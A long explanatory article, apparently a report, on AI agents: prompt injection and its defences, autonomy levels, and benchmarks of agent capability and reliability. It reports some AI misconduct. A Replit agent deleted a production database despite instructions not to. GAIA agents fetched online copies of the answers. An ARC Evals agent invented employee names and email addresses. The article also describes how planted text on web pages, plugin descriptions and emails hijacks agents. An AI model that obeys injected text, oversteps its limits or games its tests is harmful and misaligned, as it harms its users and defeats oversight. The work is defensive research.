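Each time the harness calls the model, it joins its standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and any fetched pages into one sequence of tokens. It can label the parts, and companies train models to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. But the labels are tokens too, and the model calculates its next token from the whole sequence, so a sentence on a page may still affect the output as much as one from the user.

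*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. A shop's website might look up a price with this command in SQL, a language for querying databases:

```sql
SELECT price FROM laptops WHERE name = ?
```

The website sends the command and the customer's entry separately. The database works out what the command does before it fills in the question mark, so it treats the entry only as a name to search for. If a customer types a command to delete the table, the database looks for a laptop with that name and finds none. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on websites that pasted the entry straight into the command. Language models have no equivalent of the question mark. A harness can put a web page in its own field, but the model receives the page in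 the same sequence as everything else.

An agent can't ignore what it reads, because it needs the information. An invoice, for example, properly determines how much the agent should pay. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an attack by what the writer has the authority to decide. A job applicant may describe their own qualifications in a CV, but may not tell the recruiter's agent to hire them. They also may not state that the personnel department has already approved them, even though that statement contains no command. The agent has to judge who wrote each piece of text and what that person is entitled to influence.

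Checks on the form of a tool call don't help much here, since a payment to the wrong person can pass them all.

### What researchers showed in 2023

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker can change how somebody's chatbot behaves, without having access to it, by putting text where the chatbot will find it. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on test applications they had built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and text on that page hidden from the user changed its behavior.

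The planted text could state a goal without spelling out every step, and the model might then run further searches to find support for a false claim. Greshake and colleagues also warned that an email assistant could pass an injection on to other people, and that a ChatGPT plugin that stored conversations could store the injection too. They gave examples but no success rates. A later benchmark, InjecAgent, measured how often attacks worked on GPT-4 in a ReAct loop. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) gives the rate as 24 percent, rising to 47 percent with a more forceful prompt. The best models of 2026 resist most, but not all, attacks of this kind.

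Plugin makers wrote some of the untrusted text that ChatGPT read, because ChatGPT added their plugin descriptions to the prompt. In *LLM Platform Security* (2023), Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner examined 268 plugins that were in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023 and tried out the suspicious ones.

One plugin, AMZPRO, helped people write product descriptions for Amazon, and its own description included an instruction to always reply in English. When the researchers switched it on without using it, ChatGPT answered an Urdu request in English and kept using English for the rest of the session. The description of Expedia's plugin included an instruction to use it for any question about travel. ChatGPT did so without asking, although the researchers had also switched on two competing travel plugins.

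A hostile company could have used the same method to steal, though neither example is theft. Iqbal and colleagues found six plugins that could take over a session, 27 that could hijack a user's account on another service, and 35 that could collect personal or excessive data. They note that bugs or poor design, rather than malice, may have been the cause.

Users also had to trust companies they knew little about. Plugins ran on their makers' servers, so a maker could change one after OpenAI reviewed it. One plugin for managing remote computers asked users to enter their passwords or private keys. The store also listed two plugins with the same name and code but different developers. OpenAI told Iqbal and colleagues that the issues didn't pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers disagreed and recommended that platforms host the plugins' code, require permissions as phones do, and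 run each plugin separately instead of all in one conversation.

OpenAI has since replaced plugins, but agents still depend on tools and instructions from strangers. Users of OpenClaw and similar agents share "skills", packages of instructions for using particular services. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found security vulnerabilities in 26.1 percent of 31,132 skills.

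### Three conditions for harm

An injection matters only if the agent can do something harmful. Willison gives three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker can influence, and it can communicate with the outside world. The third condition is easy to overlook, because even loading an image can send information to the server that hosts it.

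He lists more than a dozen products with this weakness since April 2023, including ChatGPT plugins. The companies fixed most of them quickly, usually by blocking the route data could leave by. But no single company can do this when a user combines tools from several makers, as the Model Context Protocol encourages.

An agent that can delete files or make payments can do damage without leaking any private data, so the ability to communicate is better understood as the ability to send data out or take other actions.

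Consider an email assistant with the request "Answer the messages that came in overnight and book any meetings people ask for." All three conditions hold, since it can search the user's mail, it reads messages from strangers, and it can send replies. The user can remove any one of them, at a price:

| Change | What an attacker loses | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sees only the message it is answering | Access to old mail, contacts and the calendar | It can't find an invoice or check whether Friday is free |
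| It reads only mail from approved senders | A way in, unless an approved sender's account is hacked or forwards the attacker's text | It can't answer a new customer |
| It writes drafts, and the user sends them | The ability to act without the user's approval | It can't finish the job overnight |

Asking for approval keeps the most features, but someone who has to approve 50 drafts every morning may stop reading them carefully.

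A less drastic rule, which David C credits to a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to lower the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. After reading a customer's message, the assistant could look up that customer's invoices but nobody else's. The harness would need a reliable way to identify the sender, and the assistant still couldn't use the user's other mail to write a better answer.

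### Training models to resist

One kind of remedy is to train the model to keep to the user's task, without limiting what the agent can do. Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test with 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan had selected from public competitions. The attacks tried to make agents leak or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1 percent of the time with one attempt and 1.0 percent with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2 percent of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24 and 53 percent against most others. Unrelated safeguards caused an older Claude model to answer in place of Fable 5.1 in 23 percent of its runs, but the older model was about equally robust. OpenAI also describes its GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6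 Sol.

A fixed collection of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0 percent after 15 attempts. In the September report, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rate for the same model was 4.8 percent. The model had not become weaker, but other details of the test had also changed.

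Anthropic therefore also reports tests with an adaptive attacker, which improves its attacks by studying what works. Gray Swan trained one against earlier Claude models on 40 programming scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26 percent of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Adding probes, separate software that checks tool results for injected instructions, reduced this to 2.05 percent of attempts and 18 scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5 without probes, only 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded, across seven scenarios, so a company's most capable model isn't necessarily its most resistant. These conditions favor the attacker, because someone attacking a real agent usually doesn't know its exact setup and may be noticed after a few failures.

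Even a low success rate for attacks can add up over many attempts, as errors do over many steps. If the attempts are independent, a filter that stops 95 percent of attacks would let at least one of 15 through 54 percent of the time. Willison calls 95 percent "very much a failing grade" in web security. Under the same assumption, an attacker who emailed 1,000 assistants with a success rate of 0.1 percent would have a 63 percent chance of hijacking at least one. In practice the attempts aren't independent, since a message that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on many others. This makes it more likely that every attempt fails, but also makes a successful attack far more damaging.

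### Restricting what the agent can do

The other kind of remedy limits what can happen when an injection fools the model. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request but not the emails, and writes the plan as a short program. An isolated model reads the emails but can't call tools, and can only extract values for the program, such as the date of a meeting. The harness tracks where each value came from and checks the tool calls against security rules. A hostile email could supply a false date, but it couldn't add a step that sends the user's contacts to a stranger.

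*ToolFence* (2026) gives a similar example with payments. The user wants to pay Alice, but a tool returns text that leads the model to propose paying Mallory. The harness finds no authorization to pay Mallory, so it blocks the payment and lets the model go on to pay Alice.

Many requests can't be planned before the agent has read anything. If the user writes "Do what my accountant asks in this morning's email", the steps depend on the email. CaMeL is much less able than a ReAct agent to adapt to what it finds.

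Wang and colleagues measured this drawback in November 2026. They converted existing agent benchmarks into tests of prompt injection and had a second model revise each attack for up to 12 rounds. The results below are for AppWorld, a simulated set of consumer apps. Spotlighting marks outside text as data, and DRIFT is another design that restricts the agent.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Score on ordinary tasks |
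|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% | 80.4% |
| DRIFT | 22.9% | 70.5% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist | 2.1% | 22.9% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent's score fell by more than half on ordinary tasks and to zero on a set of command-line tasks. The comparison is imperfect because some attacks had trouble reaching CaMeL at all. Meta-SecAlign also used a different underlying model from the others, so its low score on ordinary tasks doesn't show that training a model to resist attacks makes it less useful. Fable 5.1 is evidence that a model can be both capable and fairly resistant.

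Attacks that altered an action the agent was already going to take, such as by changing the amount of a payment, succeeded more often than attacks that added a new action. A rule that checks only the payment's recipient would miss a changed amount.

Some newer designs have reportedly done better. *SecureGARD* (2026) describes one that stopped every attack on three benchmarks, with two different models, while still letting the agent do useful work. But almost no attacks had reportedly succeeded against DRIFT and two other defenses on AgentDojo, one of those three benchmarks, and between 22.9 and 35.4 percent of attacks succeeded against them on AppWorld. SecureGARD's result would be more convincing if the design also withstood attacks adapted to it.

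### A permanent flaw or an ordinary risk?

David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" because they have no boundary between instructions and data. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Ariel Fogel of the security organization OWASP still called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

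Attacks have also appeared outside the laboratory. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The same month, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four research teams that had broken AI agents within ten days through the same underlying flaw.

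The case for treating prompt injection as an ordinary risk is that security rarely depends on perfect protection. Employees fall for fraudulent emails too, and companies contain the damage by capping spending and requiring second signatures. Models have also quickly become better at resisting attacks. In Anthropic's tests of agents that use a browser, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, succeeded 8.0 percent of the time without extra safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. For Opus 5 in 2026, no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios.

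Unlike a fraudster targeting an accountant, however, an attacker can rehearse on an exact copy of the target. The attacker can try thousands of messages on the same model in private, then send the best one to everybody who uses it. So even if attack success rates in ordinary use fell for years, a widespread attack could still come with little warning.

The argument that the flaw is permanent applies more to the model than to the whole agent. CaMeL blocked attacks even though an injection could still fool the model that read the emails, but it did so by removing much of the agent's usefulness. If designers can restore that usefulness, the model's flaw will matter less. Until then, the acceptable risk depends on what the agent controls. A 1 percent chance of a hijacking may be tolerable for an agent that compares laptops, but not for one that can empty a company's bank account. A person or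 a fixed rule has to approve that agent's payments, which would also help when it makes a harmful mistake without any attacker.

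## What autonomy requires and how far the agents fall short

An agent's autonomy depends partly on what people allow it to do and partly on what it can finish properly without help. An agent that needs a person to approve its payments is less autonomous than one that pays by itself, even if both run on the same model. AutoGPT could finish very little on its own, even though its developers allowed it to do a great deal.

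### Defining autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is "designed to operate without user involvement". On this definition, autonomy is a design decision, so a company can give the same model more or less of it by changing when the harness stops to ask the user.

In ordinary use, an autonomous agent also has to get the task done. Feng and colleagues' definition covers permitted autonomy, which is how far an agent is allowed to go without a person. Achieved autonomy is how far it can go without one and still finish the task properly.

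Capability is what an agent can do, with or without help. A very capable programming agent has little permitted autonomy if it must ask before running each command, while a simple agent can have a lot. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that works through a stream of sums in the background, unsupervised, with a calculator as its only tool. They say it has high autonomy but low agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the tools available.

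An autonomous agent has to choose at least some of its own steps, while automation only requires a machine to do work a person would otherwise do. A program that copies files to a backup disk every night may run for years without help, but it is not autonomous, because its programmer chose every step.

An agent can be autonomous without choosing its own goals. A taxi driver who picks the route works autonomously even though the passenger picked the destination. AutoGPT and BabyAGI generated new tasks, but only as steps toward a goal the user had entered.

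### Five levels, by what the user does

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and compares it with the levels now used for self-driving cars. Feng and colleagues' scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. They illustrate it with one agent, which is asked to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy. The last column shows what happens at each level when a useful article is behind a login page.

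| Level | User's role | What the user does | At the login page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | The user is doing the browsing and deals with it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | The agent reports the problem, and the user decides whether to skip the article |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | The agent asks for the login details |
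| 4 | Approver | Steps in only for obstacles and important actions | The agent asks for the login details and otherwise does without the article |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | The agent looks for another source or changes its plan |

Other scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale with one by Morris and colleagues, in which the AI is the consultant and helps only when a person calls on it.

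ChatGPT plugins belong at level 1. The user planned the work, asked for each part of it and read each answer before going on.

AutoGPT's default mode is harder to classify. It made its own plans, as agents do at the higher levels, but it paused for the user after every round, which is closer to level 1. Level 3 probably fits best, because the user could send comments, which the harness added to later prompts, but couldn't edit the plan directly. In continuous mode, AutoGPT was at level 5, since the user could only watch it or stop it.

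LangChain agents have no fixed autonomy level, because each programmer decides when to involve the user. The basic ReAct loop has no step for consulting anyone, so it runs at level 5, but usually only while it answers one question. The user then reads the answer and decides what to ask next, so the conversation as a whole is at level 1. An autonomy level therefore means little without the size of the task it applies to.

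### AutoGPT running all night

Suppose a user asks AutoGPT for a report on the electric bicycle market, switches on continuous mode and goes to bed. In the morning there is no report, because the agent repeated the same search all night. Does running for eight hours without help make it autonomous?

By Feng and colleagues' definition, it was autonomous at the highest level. But *Defining AI Agents*, a survey from September 2026, reports that fully autonomous agents "are not yet in operation". Anyone could give an agent permission to act with full autonomy in 2023, so the survey's claim makes sense only if autonomy includes getting results.

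Feng and colleagues also propose a test that takes results into account, called an assisted evaluation. The tester sets a threshold for success, then runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent misses the threshold, a person gives it level 4 help, such as approvals, then level 3 help, and so on. The agent's level is the one with the least help it needs to reach the threshold.

The agent fails to write the bicycle report without help. Asking the user to approve its actions doesn't solve this, because the user would only be approving the same search repeatedly. At level 3, the user can tell the agent to stop searching and read the pages it has already found. If the agent then writes an acceptable report, it has achieved level 3 on this task. If it succeeds only when the user plans every step, it has achieved level 1, and if it fails even then, it has achieved no level.

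This test measures achieved autonomy, so it restores the link with capability that the original definition was meant to remove. A better model needs less help and will therefore reach a higher level on the same tasks. That is a problem only if a single number has to measure both achieved and permitted autonomy. Permitted autonomy is a choice, and achieved autonomy is evidence about which choices are sensible. AutoGPT was permitted far more autonomy than it achieved, whereas a company that makes a strong agent ask before every payment permits less than the agent can achieve.

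The result also depends on the threshold. An agent might complete 60 percent of a set of tasks alone and 99 percent with a person approving its important steps. It would be at level 5 with a threshold of 50 percent, but at level 4 with a threshold of 95 percent.

### GAIA

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) tested AutoGPT and ChatGPT plugins with *GAIA* (General AI Assistants), a benchmark of 466 questions that are simple to understand but tedious to answer. One of the easier questions asks how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on acne patients in early 2018, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. A person took eight minutes to find the answer, 90.

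One of the hardest questions begins with a January 2006 NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the one who looks smaller, find the group of astronauts that person trained with, and work out which member spent the least time in space, leaving out any who never flew. The answer must include that time in minutes.

Every question has one short correct answer, so software can grade it. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and a few steps, level 2 questions need several tools and roughly five to ten steps, and level 3 questions can need any number of either. (These are levels of difficulty and have nothing to do with Feng and colleagues' levels.) The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

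| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| First page of a web search | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |

Overall, people answered 92 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15 percent. AutoGPT's scores correspond to about 22 of the 466 questions, or just under 5 percent. At level 2 it did worse than GPT-4 without tools. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the cause was the prompt and settings AutoGPT used to call the model. AutoGPT was also slow, taking an average of 7.6 minutes on a level 1 question, compared with 6.8 for a person and well under one for GPT-4 with plugins.

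The plugin score doesn't measure autonomy, because Mialon and colleagues chose the tools. For each question, they switched on either a mode for running code and reading files or up to three plugins that looked useful. They therefore describe the score as an estimate of what GPT-4 could do with ideal tool selection. AutoGPT chose its own tools, so its score of 5 percent is a better guide to what an unattended agent could do in 2023.

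The comparison slightly favors people because the 92 percent covers only questions that passed a check. Two new people answered each question, and the researchers fixed or dropped ambiguous ones. But this can't explain a gap of 77 percentage points. GAIA also leaves out much of what an autonomous agent might do. The agent reads, clicks and calculates, but never has to book, buy or send anything, so a mistake results only in a wrong answer.

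Agents now do far better. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (October 2025) reported a best result of 64.8 percent, by Claude Opus 4, on the 165 GAIA questions with public answers. By late 2026, Princeton University's *Benchmark* page on GAIA listed 15 agents with accuracies from 12.9 to 79.2 percent on the same questions. The best was still about 13 points below people's score on the full set. However, all 15 used the same harness and none of their models was newer than May 2026, so the strongest agents of December 2026 may well have closed more of the gap.

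Some of the earlier scores may be too high. Princeton researchers audited their harness and found three ways an agent could get at the answers, according to the university's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The correct answer was in a file the agent could open, the names of other files revealed that the task came from GAIA, and copies of the answers were online. In many cases agents had gone straight to an online copy. The researchers closed all three routes before producing the late-2026 figures.

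### The ARC Evals tests

Looking up a fact is only a small part of most work. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at METR, then called ARC Evals, gave agents longer tasks with real consequences. They wanted to know how close agents were to surviving on their own by earning money, renting computers and installing copies of themselves.

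They built four simple agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. Each ran in the same kind of loop as AutoGPT and had commands for running code. All but the simplest could also browse the web and hand work to a fresh copy of the agent. Each agent tried 12 tasks once, for a total of 48 runs. The easiest task was finding a password in a set of files. Harder ones included making a phone call through an online service, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, finding new employees of a company and tricking a student, who had agreed to take part, into giving up a password.

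The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs. All four agents found the password, and the other five successes were on three more of the easiest tasks. No agent completed any of the remaining eight tasks.

Many of the failures resemble AutoGPT's. One agent invented names and email addresses for the new employees and, in the phone call task, wrongly decided that its login details were invalid. One of the four agents got stuck in a loop on more than half the tasks it didn't finish. The agent that got furthest with the password trick took more than a hundred actions. But when it handed the background research to a new copy of itself, it didn't mention that the student was at Harvard, so the copy researched somebody else with the same name.

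In another task, an agent had to make sure that the program running it would restart after a crash. It guessed where the program was instead of looking it up, and wrote a script based on the guess. It then tested the script with a command that would have shut down the program if the researchers had not replaced it with a dummy.

During these runs, people checked actions that could affect the outside world and sometimes simulated the result. When a model refused a task on ethical grounds, they replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to go ahead. But they didn't help the agents solve problems, so 9 out of 48 is a fair measure of the autonomy achieved on these tasks. A small context window wasn't the main obstacle, since two of the GPT-4 agents had windows of about 32,000 tokens and the Claude agent had about 100,000, far more than AutoGPT usually had.

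Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results didn't show what the next generation of models would do. Agents have since improved so much that METR now tests them on tasks that take a person about a week. Each agent in the experiment had only one try at each task, so the results also couldn't show whether an agent that succeeded once would succeed again.

### Two agents that average 60 percent

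An agent can answer a question correctly one day and get the same question wrong the next. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) attributes this inconsistency on the GAIA benchmark to the agent's use of live web results, which change, and to the many steps it takes, any of which can turn out differently.

An average hides this. Imagine two agents that handle refund requests for a shop, and that both get 60 percent right. The steady agent always gets the same 60 percent right and always fails on the rest. The erratic agent has a 60 percent chance on every request. Two measures separate them. Pass^k is the share of tasks an agent completes in every one of k attempts, and pass@k is the share it completes in at least one. If an agent has a chance p of completing a task, and its attempts are independent, its chances on that task are

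all k attempts succeed: pᵏ

at least one succeeds: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. For three attempts this gives:

| | One attempt | Pass^3 | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic agent | 60% | 22% | 94% |

Suppose the shop gets 100 requests a day, and an employee needs five minutes to handle a request and two minutes to check an agent's decision. Without an agent, the work takes 500 minutes. Once the shop knows which kinds of request the steady agent can handle, the employee can do the other 40 without checking the rest, which takes 200 minutes. Any of the erratic agent's decisions could be wrong, so the employee has to check all 100 and redo 40, which takes 400 minutes. Only the steady agent can work unsupervised, and only on the kinds of request it is known to handle.

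The erratic agent is better when software can recognize a correct result. If it writes code that must pass a set of tests, it can retry after each failure and will succeed on 94 percent of tasks within three attempts. The steady agent would gain nothing from retrying. But nobody can write such a test for most refund decisions, and a refund paid by mistake may be hard to get back.

The measure pass^k comes from tau-bench, a 2024 test of customer service agents by Shunyu Yao, the lead researcher behind ReAct, and colleagues. A program plays a customer of an airline or an online shop, with a goal such as moving to an earlier flight. The agent talks to the customer and looks up and changes records in a database, and it must follow the company's written policies. It succeeds only if the database ends up in exactly the right state.

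### Measuring dependability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went beyond pass^k in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They looked at how engineers judge aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, found four recurring concerns, and turned these into 12 measurements for agents.

| Dimension | What it covers | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost about the same | Five runs of every task |
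| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests | Planted faults, renamed fields and five paraphrases of every task |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | GPT-4o reviewed the trajectories |

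The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were the 165 public GAIA questions and 26 of tau-bench's original 50 airline tasks. Other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1 percent could still get a high average score.

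Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. According to Princeton University's page on GPT-5.5, the model's consistency was 0.84 on tau-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, where the agent can browse the whole web.

Reliability still lags behind accuracy, but the scoring somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Most models already scored close to the maximum for robustness, so a third of the overall score had little room to improve. On GAIA, reliability ranges from 0.69 for the lowest-scoring agent to 0.85 for the highest, which is about half the distance from the lowest score to a perfect one. For accuracy, the range covers about three quarters of that distance.

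#### Consistency

For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculate the consistency of the outcome from the share of runs that succeeded, p̂:

consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Average scores on GAIA were between 0.58 and 0.84. An agent would average 0.84 if three quarters of the tasks ended the same way every time and the rest split four to one.

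The agents with the lowest accuracy, 12.9 percent, and the highest, 79.2 percent, were both among those that scored 0.84. Because an agent that consistently fails can score the same as one that mostly succeeds, the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

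The erratic agent, with its 60 percent chance on every task, should score 0.04, but over only five runs it would score 0.23 on average, because luck produces some unanimous results. The real agents score well above 0.23. In an early version of the paper, the formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. Readers noticed, and the researchers corrected it for the final version. Their general conclusion stayed the same.

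#### Faults and rewording

The agents appeared to handle faulty tools very well. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95 percent of their accuracy when Rabanser and colleagues planted faults such as timeouts and server errors. This seems to conflict with Woo and colleagues' finding that models often respond badly to error messages, but the test was gentle. A fault hit one call in five, and the harness then retried the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of recovery. If the software worked as the published outline shows, the chance that a call ended in failure was

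0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

so only about one call in 50 returned an error to the model. The result says more about the value of automatic retries than about the models' own judgment.

Rewording the tasks caused more trouble. The paraphrases imitated how people type, with abbreviations, missing capitals and occasional typos. On GAIA, agents kept between 66 and 100 percent of their accuracy. The most accurate agent kept 88 percent, falling from 79 percent of questions answered correctly to about 70. On tau-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy, perhaps because an airline agent has only a few actions to choose from, so a slight misreading usually leads to the same action.

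The paraphrases may have caused some of the loss on GAIA. GPT-4o wrote them, and the clean-up Rabanser and colleagues describe removed stray formatting and very short texts but didn't check for changes in meaning. GAIA questions depend on exact details, such as the date of a photograph, and an agent can't recover a detail lost in the paraphrase.

#### Knowing when to ask

At Feng and colleagues' level 4, the agent works alone until it needs the user, so it has to recognize when it is likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues separate this into two skills, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80 percent of the tasks where it reports 80 percent confidence. It discriminates well if its confidence is higher on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 70 percent confidence every time and is right 70 percent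 of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks it got wrong.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence ratings than failures, has improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. When a random success is compared with a random failure, the most accurate agent on GAIA rated the success higher only 57 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. This agent needs help on only a fifth of the questions, but it can't be trusted to ask for help at the right moment.

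#### Broken rules

In the airline tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones, and most violations were minor. The most common was an incorrect charge or refund amount. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to judge whether much newer models had broken a rule, and they acknowledge that this introduces errors.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

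An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100 percent confidence every time. So if models keep getting more accurate, they might become reliable as a result, and reliability would not need to be measured separately.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but consider it irrelevant in practice, because agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate agents can differ as much as the steady and erratic agents do. High accuracy on a fixed set of questions also doesn't show how an agent handles the same questions worded differently.

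How close to perfect an agent must be can be worked out for consistency. If its average accuracy is a, and repeated attempts at a task are independent, then

aᵏ ≤ pass^k ≤ a

The agent is at the lower limit if every task is equally risky, like the erratic agent, and at the upper limit if it always does the same thing on the same task, like the steady one. For five attempts:

| Accuracy | Lowest possible pass^5 | Highest possible pass^5 |
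|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 60% |
| 80% | 33% | 80% |
| 95% | 77% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 99% |

We can infer very little about an agent's consistency from an accuracy of 80 percent, roughly what the best agent in the Princeton tests scores on GAIA, but almost everything from an accuracy of 99 percent. The objection is therefore right about jobs that agents have nearly mastered. There will be more of those every year, since a shop's refund requests don't get harder when benchmarks do. But the objection is wrong about jobs at the edge of what agents can do, where people are still deciding whether to let agents work unsupervised.

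Even 99 percent accuracy doesn't limit how bad the remaining failures are. Rabanser and colleagues compare two file-managing agents, each with 80 percent accuracy, that would get the same score on a benchmark that counts successes. One puts a file in the wrong folder when it fails, while the other sometimes deletes documents permanently.

### The deleted database

In 2025, an AI agent from the programming company Replit deleted a production database, the live data behind a working service, despite instructions not to. A success rate would have counted this as one failed task, the same as a minor error such as a misspelled heading.

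Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measurements could have given a warning. A safety test could have shown that the agent's failures included irreversible ones, and a robustness test whether it still obeyed the ban when the wording or the task changed. This is plausible, but they made the argument after the incident and didn't test Replit's agent. A violation that happens once in 10,000 tasks would probably not have shown up in five runs of 26 tasks.

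The case also shows why agents need to be more dependable when they are given more autonomy. When a programming assistant only suggests commands, the programmer can refuse to run one that would delete the database, but there is no such check when an agent runs its own commands. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable without supervision. Feng and colleagues likewise think the risks of level 5 outweigh the benefits in most cases. The exceptions they suggest are sealed environments, where a mistake can't affect anything outside, and problems so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse.

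Level 4, where the agent asks before it does anything important, seems like a compromise, but Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may not reliably recognize which actions are important. A more dependable safeguard is for the harness to deny the agent permission to take dangerous actions, such as deleting the production database, whatever the model writes. This works only for dangers that somebody has thought of in advance.

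## Whether the limits lay in the model or in the software around it

A harness, the software around the model, can make an agent safer by blocking dangerous commands, but this doesn't make the agent better at its work. When AutoGPT repeated the same search all night, GPT-4 kept requesting the search and the harness kept running it, so either could have been at fault. If the model was the main limit, the simple loop of 2023 should work with a better model, whereas if the harness was, the same model should do much better in a better harness.

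Let s(m, h) be the share of tasks that model m completes in harness h. The two hypotheses are about two differences:

model effect = s(new model, old harness) − s(old model, old harness)

harness effect = s(old model, new harness) − s(old model, old harness)

Both differences can be large, but they can't always be added together, because a feature that helps one model may be useless to another. The best evidence comes from agents built after AutoGPT, and much of it is about programming, where software can test the result.

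### Better models in a simple loop

Mini-SWE-agent, a programming agent from researchers at Princeton and Stanford, is the closest thing in current use to AutoGPT's loop. PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page describes an agent of about 100 lines of code whose only tool is bash, a standard command line. The model writes a command, and the harness runs it and appends the command and its output to a history that is never shortened. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, put the whole program at about 9,000 lines, so the smaller figure covers only its core. Even so, the agent has no memory system, planner or separate checker, and SWE-bench, the project behind its usual benchmark, calls it a simple ReAct loop.

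It does differ from AutoGPT in ways that help. A command line can do far more than AutoGPT's 20 commands, and today's large context windows can hold the full history. The tasks are also clearer. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and the agent can run the code to see whether a change works.

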